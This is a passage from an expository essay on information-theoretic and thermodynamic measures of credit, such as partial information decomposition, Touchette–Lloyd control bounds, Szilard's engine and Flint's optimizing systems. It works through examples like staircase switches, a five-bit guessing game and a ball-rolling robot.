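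The measures also differ if the person at the bottom of the stairs can see the top switch and wants the stairs dark, so always sets A to match O. The light is then never on, so its entropy is 0 and neither switch has any mutual information with it. The flow from A with O imposed is also 0, because fixing the top switch fixes what the person does. The flow from O with A imposed is 1 bit. The causal strength of each arrow is 1 bit, which Janzing and his co-authors defend on the ground that without the arrow from A, the light would not stay off for both states of O. Causal strength seems the better guide here, since the person always keeps the stairs dark.

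However, causal strength does not measure success. Its *locality* postulate lets it depend only on how the outcome responds to its direct causes and how often each combination of those causes occurs. Suppose the person provides light or darkness on request, and the requests are fair coin tosses. All four combinations of switch positions then occur equally often, as they do if somebody else flicks the bottom switch at random without looking. Causal strength is therefore 1 bit per arrow for both people. To tell them apart, we have to include the request, which shares 1 bit of information with the light in the first case and 0 in the second.

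### Unique, redundant and synergistic information

Williams and Beer (2010), in *Nonnegative Decomposition of Multivariate Information*, took a different approach with *partial information decomposition*. They divide the information that two sources carry about an outcome into four parts. R is redundant information, available from either source. U_A and U_O are unique to one source, and S is *synergistic*, available only from the two together:

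MI(A;Y) = R + U_A

MI(O;Y) = R + U_O

MI(A,O;Y) = R + U_A + U_O + S

*Redundancy and synergy in dual decompositions of mutual information gain* (2016) notes that an older measure, *co-information*, equals R − S. It therefore can't distinguish a system with equal amounts of both from one with neither. Williams and Beer wanted parts that were never negative and had a clear meaning.

For the staircase light, both sides of the first two equations equal 0. If no part is negative, R, U_A and U_O must all be 0, and S is 1 bit. James and his co-authors use the same equations to explain conditioning. Since MI(A;Y|O) = U_A + S, conditioning on O drops the redundant part and adds the synergistic one. They suggest that only unique information might count as flow, in which case no information flows from either switch to the light.

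In most other systems the equations don't have a single solution, because there are three equations and four unknowns. With three sources there are 18 parts and only seven equations. So at least one part, usually R, needs a separate definition. For each possible outcome, Williams and Beer calculate how much information each source gives about that outcome on average, and keep the smaller figure. They define R as the average of these minimums.

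Critics soon found a case where this seems wrong. Suppose the outcome is a display that shows two independent fair bits. Whatever it shows, knowing either bit raises the probability of that display from ¼ to ½, so each source provides 1 bit and the minimum is 1 bit. But the sources share no information, even though they provide the same amount. *A Bivariate Measure of Redundant Information* (2012) proposed a rival measure that satisfies the *identity property*, which requires R to equal the mutual information between the two sources for a display of this kind, here 0.

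*Multivariate Partial Information Decomposition* (2025) gives a newer, competing measure of R for two sources. For each outcome, it keeps the frequencies of each source's states but redraws the two sources independently of each other. Any mutual information between the redrawn sources must then come through the outcome, and the measure counts this information as R. It also gives 0 for the display of two bits.

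The choice of definition also matters for the switch and the motor. When the switch is on half the time and the motor works half the time, the two jointly carry 0.81 bits about the shaft. The table shows how each definition divides those bits.

| Definition of R | Redundant | Unique to the switch | Unique to the motor | Synergistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Williams and Beer | 0.31 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
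| *Multivariate Partial Information Decomposition* | 0.08 | 0.23 | 0.23 | 0.27 |

Neither part has any unique information under the first definition, but most of what each part carries is unique under the second. The switch and motor are independent, so any redundancy between them must come from how the outcome depends on them, and the definitions differ on how much redundancy this can create.

Further work on definitions has not settled this because some of the properties people want are incompatible. *Reconsidering unique information* (2014) proved that no decomposition can satisfy Williams and Beer's axioms and the identity property without negative parts. The usual counterexample has three sources, two independent fair bits and their exclusive-or, and an outcome that consists of all three. Any two bits determine the third, so the outcome has only 2 bits of entropy. The identity property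 implies that no two sources share any information. But each source's bit is also available from the other two sources together, which makes three separate parts of 1 bit each. These add up to 3 bits, more than the outcome's 2, so some other part must be negative.

One could respond by abandoning the identity property. But Matthias, Makkeh and colleagues (2025) ruled out much of this approach in *Novel Inconsistency Results for Partial Information Decomposition*, proving that three properties of ordinary mutual information conflict in a decomposition. Mutual information is never negative, it doesn't change when the states are relabelled, and it obeys a *chain rule*, which says that information about a pair of variables is the information about the first plus the information about the second once you know the first.

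The staircase light is enough to show the conflict. We can calculate the redundant information that A and O carry about the pair (A, Y) in either order. If we start with A, the top switch, O, carries no information about it, so the redundancy is 0. Once we know A, the source A adds no information about Y, so the redundancy is 0 again, and the total is 0. If we start with Y, neither source alone carries any information about it, so the redundancy is 0. But once we know Y, either source is enough to determine A, which gives 1 bit. The total is now 1 bit, although we changed only the order of the pair.

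*The mathematical landscape of partial information decomposition* (Liardi, Down and colleagues, 2026) reviews the field, counting at least 19 approaches and finding no consensus on which is best. It checks each measure against each proposed property, which helps someone who already knows which properties a task requires. *Partial Effective Information Decomposition for Synergistic Causality* (2026) matches its own decomposition to the standard one by assuming four axioms: the order of the sources doesn't matter, a source's redundancy with itself is its mutual information, adding a source never increases redundancy, and the chain rule holds. Liardi and colleagues include a proof that these four axioms are incompatible as they formulate them, so the match can't hold for all variables unless the second paper uses a weaker version of at least one.

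So the recent work doesn't single out one decomposition, and no future measure can have all the properties that people have asked for. One could still choose a measure for a particular purpose, but would have to justify that choice separately, as with the weights in a weighted Shapley value.

### How far apart the measures are

When the two inputs, A and O, are independent and the outcome Y has no memory, the measures of flow reduce to two quantities. The first is the mutual information MI(A;Y), which Ay and Polani's flow also equals when O is left alone. The second is MI(A;Y|O), which equals conditional transfer entropy, causal strength, and Ay and Polani's flow when O is imposed. With mutual information as the coalition value, the first is A's value by itself and the second is its marginal counterfactual. The two differ by the interaction term, and the Shapley value is halfway between them.

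| Credit for one input, in bits | Staircase light | Switch, with a motor that works half the time | Display of two bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| MI(A;Y) | 0 | 0.31 | 1 |
| Shapley value | 0.50 | 0.41 | 1 |
| MI(A;Y\|O) | 1 | 0.50 | 1 |
| Interaction term | 1 | 0.19 | 0 |

"Information flow" thus refers to a family of measures. For two independent bits, the measures compared here disagree exactly when the bits interact. Partial information decompositions can disagree even without a net interaction. For the display of two bits, Williams and Beer's definition makes the redundancy R and the synergy S both 1 bit, while the identity property makes both 0. The interaction term, S − R, is 0 in either case.

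The Shapley value avoids that dispute. It gives A a credit of U_A + (R + S)/2. A definition that increases R also increases S and decreases U_A by the same amount, so the credit doesn't change. The switch gets 0.41 bits under both definitions in the earlier table, even though only one of them gives it any unique information.

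## A sensor and an actuator: what one bit of observation can be worth

Someone who could see the top switch on the staircase kept the light off by always setting the bottom switch to match. If the top switch was equally likely to be in either position, one bit of observation removed one bit of uncertainty about the light. The physicists Hugo Touchette and Seth Lloyd proved a theorem that generalizes this one-to-one relation. The theorem resembles the conjecture refuted by Wentworth's password example, but it concerns uncertainty rather than capacity. It also makes a much larger allowance for what can be done without observation.

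Touchette and Lloyd's *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems* describes a controller as a *sensor*, which measures the state of a system, and an *actuator*, which changes that state. The sensor is the chooser and the actuator is the effector, because the sensor's reading determines which change the actuator makes.

### A limit on sighted control

Let X be the state of the system at the start, A the action and Y the state afterwards. The dynamics, which are fixed, give the probability of each final state for every combination of starting state and action. Control usually means turning a wide range of starting states into a narrow range of final ones, so Touchette and Lloyd measure success by the fall in entropy, H(X) − H(Y). Their theorem is

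H(X) − H(Y) ≤ B + MI(X;A)

The last term is the mutual information between the starting state and the action, which is 0 for a blind policy. B is the largest fall in entropy that any blind policy can achieve from any starting distribution, not just the actual one. Choosing actions at random never helps a blind policy here, so we can find B by checking only policies that always take the same action.

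B depends on what the actuator can do. A brake that stops a wheel from any speed removes all uncertainty about the speed without measuring it, so B is large. On the staircase, B is 0, because leaving a switch alone or flipping it only relabels the states of the light.

The proof takes four steps.

1. Collect all the occasions on which a sighted policy takes a particular action a. On those occasions, it does exactly what a blind policy that always takes a would do, starting from the distribution of X given a. So H(X|a) − H(Y|a) can't exceed B.
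2. Average over the actions to get H(X|A) − H(Y|A) ≤ B.
3. Add MI(X;A), which is H(X) − H(X|A), to both sides. This gives H(X) − H(Y|A) ≤ B + MI(X;A).
4. Knowing the action can't increase the average uncertainty about Y, so H(Y) is at least H(Y|A). Replacing H(Y|A) with H(Y) can therefore only lower the left-hand side.

A controller can fall short of this limit even if its sensor works well. Suppose the person on the stairs misreads the top switch one time in ten. If the switch is equally likely to be in either position, the reading carries 0.53 bits, and acting on it lowers the light's entropy by the same amount, the most the theorem allows. But if the switch is in one particular position nine times in ten, the reading carries 0.21 bits and using it doesn't help. Someone who trusts it leaves the light on one time in ten, the same as someone who never touches the bottom switch. Touchette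 and Lloyd define a controller's efficiency as the extra fall in entropy from using the sensor divided by the information the sensor gathers. The efficiency is 100% in the first case and 0% in the second.

The actuator's settings matter too. In another of their examples, a controller measures an object's displacement from its target and moves it back. The displacement and the measurement error are both normally distributed. If the displacement has three times the variance of the error, the measurement provides 1 bit of information about the displacement. Moving the object back by the whole measured distance lowers the entropy of its position by only 0.79 bits, because the full measurement error remains in the new position. Moving it back by three quarters of that distance lowers the entropy by 1 bit.

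For a system that generates its own uncertainty, B is negative. Touchette and Lloyd simulated the logistic map, a simple formula that produces a chaotic sequence of numbers. At one setting, uncertainty about the next number grows by about 0.59 bits per step, so the sensor must supply at least that much information per step to stop the growth. They followed about 10,000 trajectories under a standard method of controlling chaos. A sensor that rounded its readings kept the system nearly as well confined as the theorem allows, but a sensor with random noise did noticeably worse.

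### Five bits in a guessing game

In the following game, the value of one observation can depend on what else the player observes. A computer picks one of the 32 five-bit strings at random, and the player submits a string. If the two match, the computer outputs 00000. Otherwise, it outputs the string it picked. The player wants the output to be as predictable as possible.

With no information, the player's best strategy is to always submit the same string, say 11111. The output is then 00000 if the computer picked 00000 or 11111, which has probability 2/32, and each of the other 30 possible outputs has probability 1/32. The entropy is 2/32 × 4 + 30/32 × 5 = 4.94 bits, slightly below the original 5. A player who sees k digits should copy them and fill the rest with 1s, which matches 2ᵏ of the 32 strings.

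| Digits seen | Strings matched | Output entropy (bits) | Fall from 5 bits | Gain from the latest digit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 4.94 | 0.06 | – |
| 1 | 2 | 4.85 | 0.15 | 0.09 |
| 2 | 4 | 4.64 | 0.36 | 0.21 |
| 3 | 8 | 4.11 | 0.89 | 0.53 |
| 4 | 16 | 2.83 | 2.17 | 1.28 |
| 5 | 32 | 0 | 5.00 | 2.83 |

The fifth digit carries only 1 bit but lowers the entropy by 2.83 bits, because it makes the other four more useful. This doesn't violate the theorem, because the limit applies to the total reduction. It can look like a violation, especially of the theorem's first version. Touchette and Lloyd wrote in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control* that each bit a controller gathers can lower the entropy by at most one bit more than blind control could. In this game B is 1 bit, which a blind player achieves if the computer picks only between 00000 and 11111, since submitting 11111 then always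 produces 00000. The limit therefore allows a player who has seen four digits to lower the entropy by up to 5 bits, but that player lowers it by only 2.17.

Seeing all five digits is worth 5 − 0.06 = 4.94 bits, which we can divide among the digits. Each digit's marginal counterfactual is 2.83 bits, because covering any one digit raises the output entropy from 0 to 2.83 bits. These credits add up to 14.1 bits, almost three times the total gain. Each digit's Shapley value is the average of the five gains in the last column, 0.99 bits. Each digit's information is 1 bit.

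The Shapley value and the information are nearly equal here only because a player who sees everything can remove all 5 bits of uncertainty. If tape permanently covers the last digit, the four visible digits are together worth 2.11 bits, so each one's Shapley value drops to 0.53 bits, while its information is still 1 bit.

We can divide the whole 5-bit fall between a sensor that reads the digits and an actuator that submits a string. The sensor alone achieves nothing, because without a submission the output is the string the computer picked. The actuator alone achieves 0.06 bits by submitting 11111. The interaction term is therefore 4.94 bits.

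| Rule | Sensor | Actuator | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal counterfactual | 4.94 | 5.00 | 9.94 |
| Shapley value | 2.47 | 2.53 | 5.00 |
| Information about the computer's string | 5.00 | 0 | 5.00 |
| Information shared with the output | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Both information rules give the actuator no credit because, like the reliable motor, it never fails. The sensor gets no credit for information shared with the output, because the output is 00000 whatever the sensor saw. This is typical of good control. Touchette and Lloyd show that if every action lowers the entropy by the same amount, whether or not the controller looks, then one that looks reaches the limit exactly when its action shares no information with the final state. A rule that credits controllers for this shared information would therefore give the best ones no credit.

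### Why the limit is not a division of credit

The two terms on the right of the theorem, B and the mutual information, are not the actuator's and the sensor's shares of the credit. In the guessing game, B is 1 bit and the mutual information is 5, which add up to 6 bits when the fall is only 5. Giving the actuator 1 bit would also credit it with something it never did, because B comes from a different starting distribution. From the actual one, the best blind player achieves 0.06 bits.

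The information term doesn't depend on whether the information helped. If a player sees all five digits and submits the opposite of each, their action carries 5 bits about the computer's string. But this player never matches the string and lowers the entropy by 0, which is worse than always submitting 11111.

The theorem is more useful for detecting a sensor than for crediting one. Suppose we watch only the outputs and find an entropy of 2.83 bits. The entropy has fallen by 2.17 bits, which is 1.17 more than B, so the player must have had at least 1.17 bits of information. The player actually saw four digits. If we can also see which strings the player submits, we can stop at the third step of the proof and use H(Y|A), which is 0.94 bits. This raises the lower bound on the player's information to 3.06 bits.

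The theorem would be stricter but false if we calculated B from the actual starting distribution. In a modified version of the game, the computer picks one of two strings, each with probability ½, and a wrong guess makes it output one of the 31 strings other than 00000 at random. A sighted player uses 1 bit of information to lower the entropy from 1 bit to 0. A blind player guesses wrong half the time, which raises the entropy to 3.48 bits, a fall of −2.48. The stricter theorem would then limit the sighted player to a fall of −2.48 + 1 = −1.48 bits, but the player achieves a fall of 1 bit. If we allow any starting distribution, B is 0, because a blind player can be right every time if the computer always picks the same string. The limit is then 1 bit, which is exactly what the sighted player achieves.

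The same allowance explains why a password doesn't violate the theorem. Suppose entering the right 50-bit password wipes a memory of a million random bits. Someone who reads the password can lower the entropy by a million bits with 50 bits of information. But one of the starting distributions in the definition of B makes the password certain, and under that distribution a blind policy that always enters it also wipes the memory. B is therefore a million bits, and the theorem's upper limit on the fall in entropy is 1,000,050 bits. The theorem holds, but this limit is too loose for someone who sees the wiped memory to conclude that anybody read the password.

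Measuring success by average utility instead of entropy would make the allowance even more generous. A blind policy that could choose its starting state would choose the state and action that together raise utility most, and no sighted policy can beat that on average. The blind term alone would then limit how much any policy could raise average utility, so the information term would be unnecessary.

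### Aiming at a goal instead of low entropy

A generalization from August 2026 avoids much of this problem by replacing entropy with distance from a goal. The goal is a probability distribution over outcomes, which may be spread out or concentrated on one result. A policy's loss is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the goal and the distribution of outcomes it produces, averaged over the situations it encounters. If the goal is to succeed, the loss in each situation is −log₂ of the chance of success, so a policy that always succeeds has a loss of 0.

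The theorem compares the policy with a blurred copy that takes the same actions in the same overall proportions, but regardless of the situation. This is the same baseline as replacing the crane operator with a random past lift. The policy's mutual information with the situation is at least the blurred copy's loss minus the policy's loss, minus a correction that is zero if the policy meets the goal exactly.

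In one example, it rains on half of all days, at random, and the goal is to go outside suitably equipped. The policy can go out with an umbrella, go out without one or stay at home. A policy that doesn't look at the weather can do no better than toss a coin to decide whether to take the umbrella, which gives a loss of 1 bit. A policy that is always suitably equipped therefore needs at least 1 bit of information about the weather.

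Touchette and Lloyd's theorem can't establish this for a policy that succeeds 99% of the time. The weather has an entropy of 1 bit and the outcome, success or failure, has an entropy of 0.08 bits, so the policy reduces entropy by 0.92 bits. A blind policy that always stays at home reduces it by the full 1 bit, because it fails every day and its outcome has no entropy. B is therefore at least 1 bit, which is more than 0.92, so the theorem doesn't show that the successful policy ever looked out of the window.

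The second example is a computer service with six possible faults and five repairs, where every fault has at least one repair that works. The new theorem gives a lower bound on the information a policy needs to always choose a working repair. An iterative calculation finds the loss of the best blind policy by starting with all repairs equally likely and adjusting their probabilities. It uses no data about the policy under test.

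In a version simple enough to solve by hand, four faults are equally likely. Repair 1 fixes two of them, and repairs 2 and 3 each fix one of the others. The best blind policy chooses repair 1 half the time and repairs 2 and 3 a quarter of the time each, for a loss of ½ × 1 + ¼ × 2 + ¼ × 2 = 1.5 bits. An engineer who always restores the service must therefore have at least 1.5 bits of information about the fault. Identifying the fault completely would take 2 bits, but the engineer doesn't need to distinguish between the two that repair 1 fixes.

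Touchette and Lloyd's theorem gives a minimum of only 0.42 bits for the same engineer, because the entropy falls by 2 bits, from 2 to 0, and B is log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits. A blind engineer achieves a reduction of B by always using repair 2 when one of the three faults that it doesn't fix has occurred. The service then stays down every time, so the outcome is perfectly predictable.

The new theorem is useful for dividing credit mainly because it bounds a marginal counterfactual, the policy's gain from observing the situation. This gain is the blurred copy's loss minus the policy's loss, measured in bits of log probability. If the policy always succeeds, the gain can't exceed the policy's mutual information with the situation. For example, if the goal is just to open the lock, the 50-bit password is worth exactly 50 bits, however much the channel behind it can carry. The bound doesn't determine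 how to divide the gain between the password and the lock.

Both theorems cover a single action. In *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026) consider a policy that acts repeatedly in an environment with n states and m possible actions in each. The policy has a fixed action for every state, so there are mⁿ policies. To represent complete initial ignorance of how the environment responds, they treat all possible sets of transition probabilities as equally likely.

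Suppose we then learn which policy earns the most reward, where the reward depends on the states visited and is not the same in every state. Swapping the effects of two actions in a state turns an environment where one policy is best into one where another is best, so each of the mⁿ policies is best in an equal share of the possible environments. Learning the best policy therefore leaves 1 in mⁿ of the environments, which gives n log₂ m bits of information. With ten states and four actions, this is 20 bits.

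The figure does not depend on how much more reward the best policy gets than the worst, as long as the reward differs between at least two states. As a measure of credit, it would therefore have the same defect as the password's 50 bits.

### Szilard's engine

When the system is a gas and the actuator is a piston, physics sets a price for each bit. In the 19th century, James Clerk Maxwell imagined a being, later called Maxwell's demon, that lowers the entropy of a gas by using information about its molecules. In 1929, the physicist Leo Szilard reduced the idea to an engine with a single molecule. Sagawa and Ueda (2007), in *Second Law of Thermodynamics with Discrete Quantum Feedback Control*, describe its cycle:

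1. Put one molecule in a box that is in contact with surroundings at a constant temperature.
2. Slide in a partition that divides the box into two equal halves.
3. Measure which half contains the molecule.
4. Remove the empty half. If the molecule is in the right half, move that half to the left.
5. Let the half expand slowly to the size of the original box. The molecule pushes the wall outwards and does work, and the surroundings replace the energy as heat.

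*Performance limits of information engines* (2024) describes a version of the engine in which the expanding gas lifts a mass. The work per cycle is kT ln 2, where T is the temperature and k is Boltzmann's constant, which converts temperature into energy. At room temperature, this is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules.

Sagawa and Ueda proved that no feedback of this kind can do better. If W is the work extracted, ΔF is the change in the system's free energy (the energy available to do work at a fixed temperature) and I is the information from the measurement, then

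W ≤ −ΔF + kT I

Physicists usually measure I in nats, which use natural logarithms, so 1 bit is ln 2 ≈ 0.69 nats. In Szilard's engine, the gas ends in the state it began in, so ΔF is 0 and the limit is kT ln 2 for one bit. Touchette and Lloyd reached a similar limit on heat by multiplying both sides of their theorem by kT ln 2. Their blind term has much the same role as −ΔF, which is the most work anyone could extract without measuring.

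We can divide the work between a sensor, the device that measures and remembers the molecule's position, and an actuator, the box with its moving walls. The sensor alone does no work. Without a measurement, I is 0, so the box alone can't do positive work on average over a cycle either. Both parts are needed, as with the switch and the motor, so each has a marginal counterfactual of kT ln 2 and a Shapley value of half that.

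The limit makes the work proportional to the information, but that doesn't justify crediting all the work to the sensor, because the energy came from the surroundings as heat and nobody could have collected it without a moving wall. The proportionality does show how to divide the work among separate measurements. Suppose ten separate boxes each contain one molecule, and all the boxes and pistons are in place. Each measurement then adds kT ln 2 whether or not anyone makes the other nine, so marginal counterfactuals and Shapley values both credit each measurement with kT ln 2. In the guessing game, by contrast, the digits were worth little until the player saw nearly all of them.

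The credit also depends on where we draw the boundary of the system. The sensor has to clear its memory before the next cycle, which takes at least as much work as the information made available, according to *Work extraction with feedback control using limited resources* (Hartle, Wolpert and colleagues, 2024). If we include that work, the engine's net work over a complete cycle is at most 0 and there is no gain to divide. *Fundamental limits for thermodynamic control with quantum feedback* (2025) extends this accounting to quantum memory and quantum feedback, where any extra work gained from the feedback must still be offset elsewhere in the cycle.

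### A particle that climbs a staircase

Szilard's engine remained a thought experiment for about eighty years. Toyabe, Sagawa and colleagues (2010), in *Information heat engine*, reported the first laboratory version of this conversion of information into energy. They joined two plastic beads, each 287 nanometres across, and pinned the pair at one point to a glass surface under a liquid. Collisions with the liquid's molecules made the pair rotate at random. Electrodes produced a field that acted like a spiral staircase. The pair occasionally climbed a step by chance, but it stepped down more often than up, so left alone it descended.

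Every 44 milliseconds, a camera measured the particle's angle. If the particle had moved up the side of its step into a particular region, a computer shifted the field so that the particle would probably settle on the next step up. Otherwise, the computer did nothing. This is like placing a block behind a ball whenever it happens to roll uphill.

The particle was in the chosen region 5.9% of the time, so each measurement carried 0.22 nats, or 0.32 bits. With the shortest delay between measurement and shift, 1.1 milliseconds, the particle's gain in free energy per cycle exceeded the work the shifts did on it by 0.062 kT. The most this excess could be was 0.22 kT, so the engine converted 28% of its information into free energy.

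The second law allows the particle a net gain of at most 0 when either the camera or the shifting field is missing. If we count the gain as 0 in those cases, the camera and the field get equal credit. Each has a marginal counterfactual of 0.062 kT and a Shapley value of 0.031 kT per cycle. Crediting the camera at the full rate of kT per nat would give it 0.22 kT, more than three times the whole apparatus's gain.

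When the delay between the measurement and the shift in the field was long, the particle slipped back before the field shifted, and it went down the staircase even though the camera was still taking measurements. Toyabe and colleagues therefore used a separate quantity, *feedback efficacy*, to measure how efficiently the control used its information. They ran the cycles in reverse and added up the probabilities that the particle would retrace its route, with and without a shift. In this set-up, the sum would be 2 for perfect control and 1 for no feedback, and it approached 1 as the delay grew.

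Accounts of the experiment differ on what to credit. Toyabe and colleagues call the information the resource for the extra free energy. A later account, *Information Thermodynamics* (2011), instead names the thermal fluctuations of the surroundings, which feedback control rectifies. Both descriptions fit the same measurements. The energy came from collisions with the liquid, and the information made it possible to keep the gains from the useful ones, so the disagreement is the same as the one about the switch and the motor. The computer and camera used far more energy than the particle gained, but Toyabe and colleagues suggest that information could carry energy to machines too small to drive directly.

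Later experiments have concentrated on increasing the power and efficiency of such engines, according to *Experimental Realizations of Information Engines* (2025). Some use a box that holds a single electron. Hartle and colleagues explain that the controller raises the energy of a level when the electron isn't in it, which takes no work. If a faulty measurement leads the controller to raise an occupied level, it must do work to lift the electron, so a sensor's errors can use up work as well as miss a chance to extract it.

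Measuring more often doesn't necessarily help. In the staircase experiment, the particle settled within its step in about 10 milliseconds, much less than the 44 milliseconds between measurements. If a controller measures again before the system has time to change, the second reading partly repeats the first. Cao and Feito (2012), in *Open Problems on Information and Feedback Controlled Systems*, show that each measurement lowers the entropy only by the information that earlier control actions didn't already provide.

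They also describe limits for *flashing ratchets*, in which a controller moves particles by switching a field on and off. The largest possible increase in power over blind control is proportional to the information in each measurement, while the largest possible increase in the flow of particles is proportional to the square root of that information. Cutting the information to a quarter therefore cuts the limit for power to a quarter but only halves the limit for flow, so even in one machine the value of a bit depends on which result we measure.

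### When the energy is already there

Hartle and colleagues contrast Szilard's engine with a cheeseburger. Someone puts the cheeseburger in one of two boxes, with equal probability, and you can open only one. Learning which box it is in takes 1 bit and doubles the energy you can expect to get. The gain is roughly 10²⁶ times kT ln 2.

This doesn't violate the thermodynamic limit, because the energy was in the cheeseburger before the measurement. It belongs to the limit's free-energy term, and the information term is still only kT ln 2. Hartle and colleagues attribute the bit's large value to the restriction on what the controller can do. An unrestricted controller could extract all the stored free energy without a measurement. A measurement would then add at most kT ln 2, which clearing the memory would use up.

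Suppose the cheeseburger contains 300 kilocalories, and we divide the credit for them between the knowledge of which box it is in and the hand that reaches into a box. The knowledge alone gets you nothing, the hand alone gets you 150 kilocalories on average, and both together get you 300. The marginal counterfactuals are 150 for the knowledge and 300 for the hand, and the Shapley values are 75 and 225. The Shapley values for the one-bit password and the million-bit channel were in the same ratio, one to three. If you may open both boxes, the hand alone gets you 300 kilocalories, and the knowledge gets no credit under either rule, although it is still 1 bit.

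An ordinary switch is more like the cheeseburger than like Szilard's engine. Suppose it connects a motor to a battery and the motor does 1,000 joules of work, about 3 × 10²³ times the most work one bit allows an engine to extract from a gas at room temperature. Doubling the battery's stored energy can double the switch's marginal counterfactual and Shapley value, but the switch's position still carries at most 1 bit. In Szilard's engine, a larger box or a stronger piston wouldn't increase either value, because one bit can yield at most kT ln 2 of work per cycle.

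## A ball, a valley and a robot: parts that can each do the job

In most of the pairs so far, at least one part could do little without the other, but here either the slope or the robot can bring the ball to the bottom of the valley. *The ground of optimization* (Flint, 2020), an essay on what makes a physical system count as optimizing, describes a ball that rolls to the lowest point from anywhere in a valley. Flint then adds a robot whose goal is to get the ball there. A barrier across the slope would stop a rolling ball, but a capable robot would lift the ball over it.

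Flint gives no figures, so these numbers are invented. Of 100 starting situations, the ball reaches the target in 80 with the valley alone, 90 with the robot alone (working on flat ground), 98 with both, and none with neither.

| Rule | Valley | Robot | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each part alone | 80 | 90 | 170 |
| Shapley value | ½ (80 + 8) = 44 | ½ (90 + 18) = 54 | 98 |
| Marginal counterfactual | 98 − 90 = 8 | 98 − 80 = 18 | 26 |

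The interaction term is 98 − 80 − 90 = −72. It was positive for the switch and the motor, and their counterfactuals added up to twice the total. Here the counterfactuals add up to about a quarter of the total. They also fell short of the total for Newton and Leibniz.

To see where the 72 comes from, suppose a barrier blocks the slope in 20 situations and the robot is broken in 10, with both problems in 2. Then there are 18 situations that only the robot can handle, 8 that only the valley can, and 72 in which either would do. Marginal counterfactuals credit nobody with those 72. Crediting each part with what it does alone counts them twice, and the Shapley value gives each part 36. (Other breakdowns fit the same totals. If 3 of the 98 successes needed both parts, then either part would do in 75, and the interaction term would still be 3 − 75 = −72.)

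When either part would do in a single situation, the Shapley value gives each part ½, just as it does when both are necessary. So you can't tell from a half share whether a part is indispensable or superfluous. For somebody thinking of selling the robot, the relevant number is the 18 successes they would lose, rather than its Shapley value of 54. But adding up the counterfactual losses for the two parts gives only 26, while removing both parts would lose 98 successes.

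### Who moved the ball

When parts are redundant, we can sometimes find out which one did the job. Suppose the robot always waits a minute and acts only if the ball hasn't arrived. The slope then brings the ball down in 80 situations and the robot in another 18. If the robot instead picks up the ball immediately, it accounts for 90 and the slope for 8. These are the credits from the two orders of arrival that the Shapley value averages, so we could choose the right order by watching a video recording. We couldn't choose an order for the switch and the motor this way, because neither turns the shaft without the other. Coalition values include whether the ball arrived, but not which part moved it.

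Mutual information leaves it out too. If the slope is either clear or blocked, and the robot either working or broken, the outcome has an entropy of 0.14 bits. The slope's state gives 0.05 bits about the outcome, the robot's state gives 0.07, and the remaining 0.02 are available only from both together. The interaction is positive on this measure because, although either part can do the job alone, the ball stays put only if the slope is blocked and the robot is broken. Mutual information doesn't depend on which outcome we call success, so it treats the valley and the robot the same way as the switch and the motor.

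### Which disturbances we count

The robot matters most when a barrier blocks the ball, so its credit depends on how many barriers are in our list of situations. Let b be the fraction with a barrier and f the fraction with a broken robot. If the two problems occur independently, as in the 100 situations above, the Shapley values are

valley: ½ (1 − b)(1 + f)

robot: ½ (1 − f)(1 + b)

The table gives the results per 100 situations, with the valley's credit before the robot's.

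| Barriers | Broken robots | Successes with both parts | Marginal counterfactuals | Shapley values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 100 | 0 and 0 | 50 and 50 |
| 20 | 10 | 98 | 8 and 18 | 44 and 54 |
| 80 | 10 | 92 | 2 and 72 | 11 and 81 |
| 20 | 50 | 90 | 40 and 10 | 60 and 30 |
| 100 | 10 | 90 | 0 and 90 | 0 and 90 |

A working robot behaves the same way in every row, and so does a clear slope. If nothing ever goes wrong, either part can be removed without loss, so both counterfactuals are 0, although removing both parts would lose everything.

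Flint notes that the robot also makes the system fragile in new ways. A single flipped bit can disable the robot, whereas few microscopic changes would stop a ball from rolling downhill. A dead robot does no harm in the valley, since the slope still works, but a robot whose goal has been reversed carries the ball to the highest point. Suppose 5 of the 10 broken robots do this, and 4 of those 5 are on a clear slope. Successes with both parts fall from 98 to 94, and the Shapley values fall to 42 and 52, so the valley loses credit for a fault in the robot.

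It isn't obvious which disturbances belong on the list. *Selection vs Control* (Demski, 2019) explains why this problem is worse for some optimizers than for others. A search program can generate and score many candidate solutions, so we can compare its final choice with a random one from an explicit set. A *controller*, such as a heat-seeking missile, follows only one path, so the alternatives are counterfactual and it is less clear what the unoptimized baseline should be. The robot is a controller in this sense. It faces one situation in each run, and the other 99 on our list are hypothetical.

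The definition of an optimizing system requires the system to reach its target despite disturbances. A critical review published with Flint's essay calls this requirement redundant, because a disturbance can't keep the system from its target if it leaves the system at another starting point from which it reaches that target. If that is right, choosing the disturbances amounts to choosing the starting points, and we can't use one choice to justify the other. Somebody deciding whether to keep the robot can at least use the barriers they expect on their own hillside.

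### Flint's case for crediting the whole system

Flint would not divide the 98. He defines an *optimizing system* as one that tends to move from any configuration in a large set, the *basin of attraction*, to a much smaller set of target configurations, and continues to do so when disturbed. For the ball, the basin is every position in the valley and the target is the bottom. Billiard balls don't qualify, because moving one changes where they all come to rest. A capped bottle, an example Flint takes from Daniel Filan, doesn't qualify either, because the cap keeps water in but nothing returns a drop that has got out.

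Yudkowsky measures optimization by how improbable the finished result was, whereas Flint looks at how much disturbance the whole physical system can absorb. This makes optimization a matter of degree in Flint's account. Adding the robot leaves the target unchanged but lets the system cope with more obstacles, so it optimizes more strongly. Flint's approach doesn't require us to identify an engine of optimization separate from the thing it optimizes.

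Some systems do separate into a part that optimizes and a part that is optimized, and Flint calls the degree of this separation *duality*. A robot moving a vase is highly dualistic. If you push the vase around, the robot corrects for it, but if you cut a wire in the robot, everything may stop. A tree also optimizes, since it grows towards its full size from a seed or a sapling and can sprout a new trunk after someone cuts it down, but it isn't dualistic because it has no separate part that does the optimizing.

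Flint considers two candidates for the tree's engine. Natural selection explains how trees came to exist, but it isn't part of the patch of ground where this one is growing. DNA is a better candidate, since it stays the same throughout the tree's life and small changes to it can be disastrous. But every cell has a copy, so damaging a few has little effect. DNA also does nothing without the cell's machinery and the water and nutrients that the rest of the tree collects.

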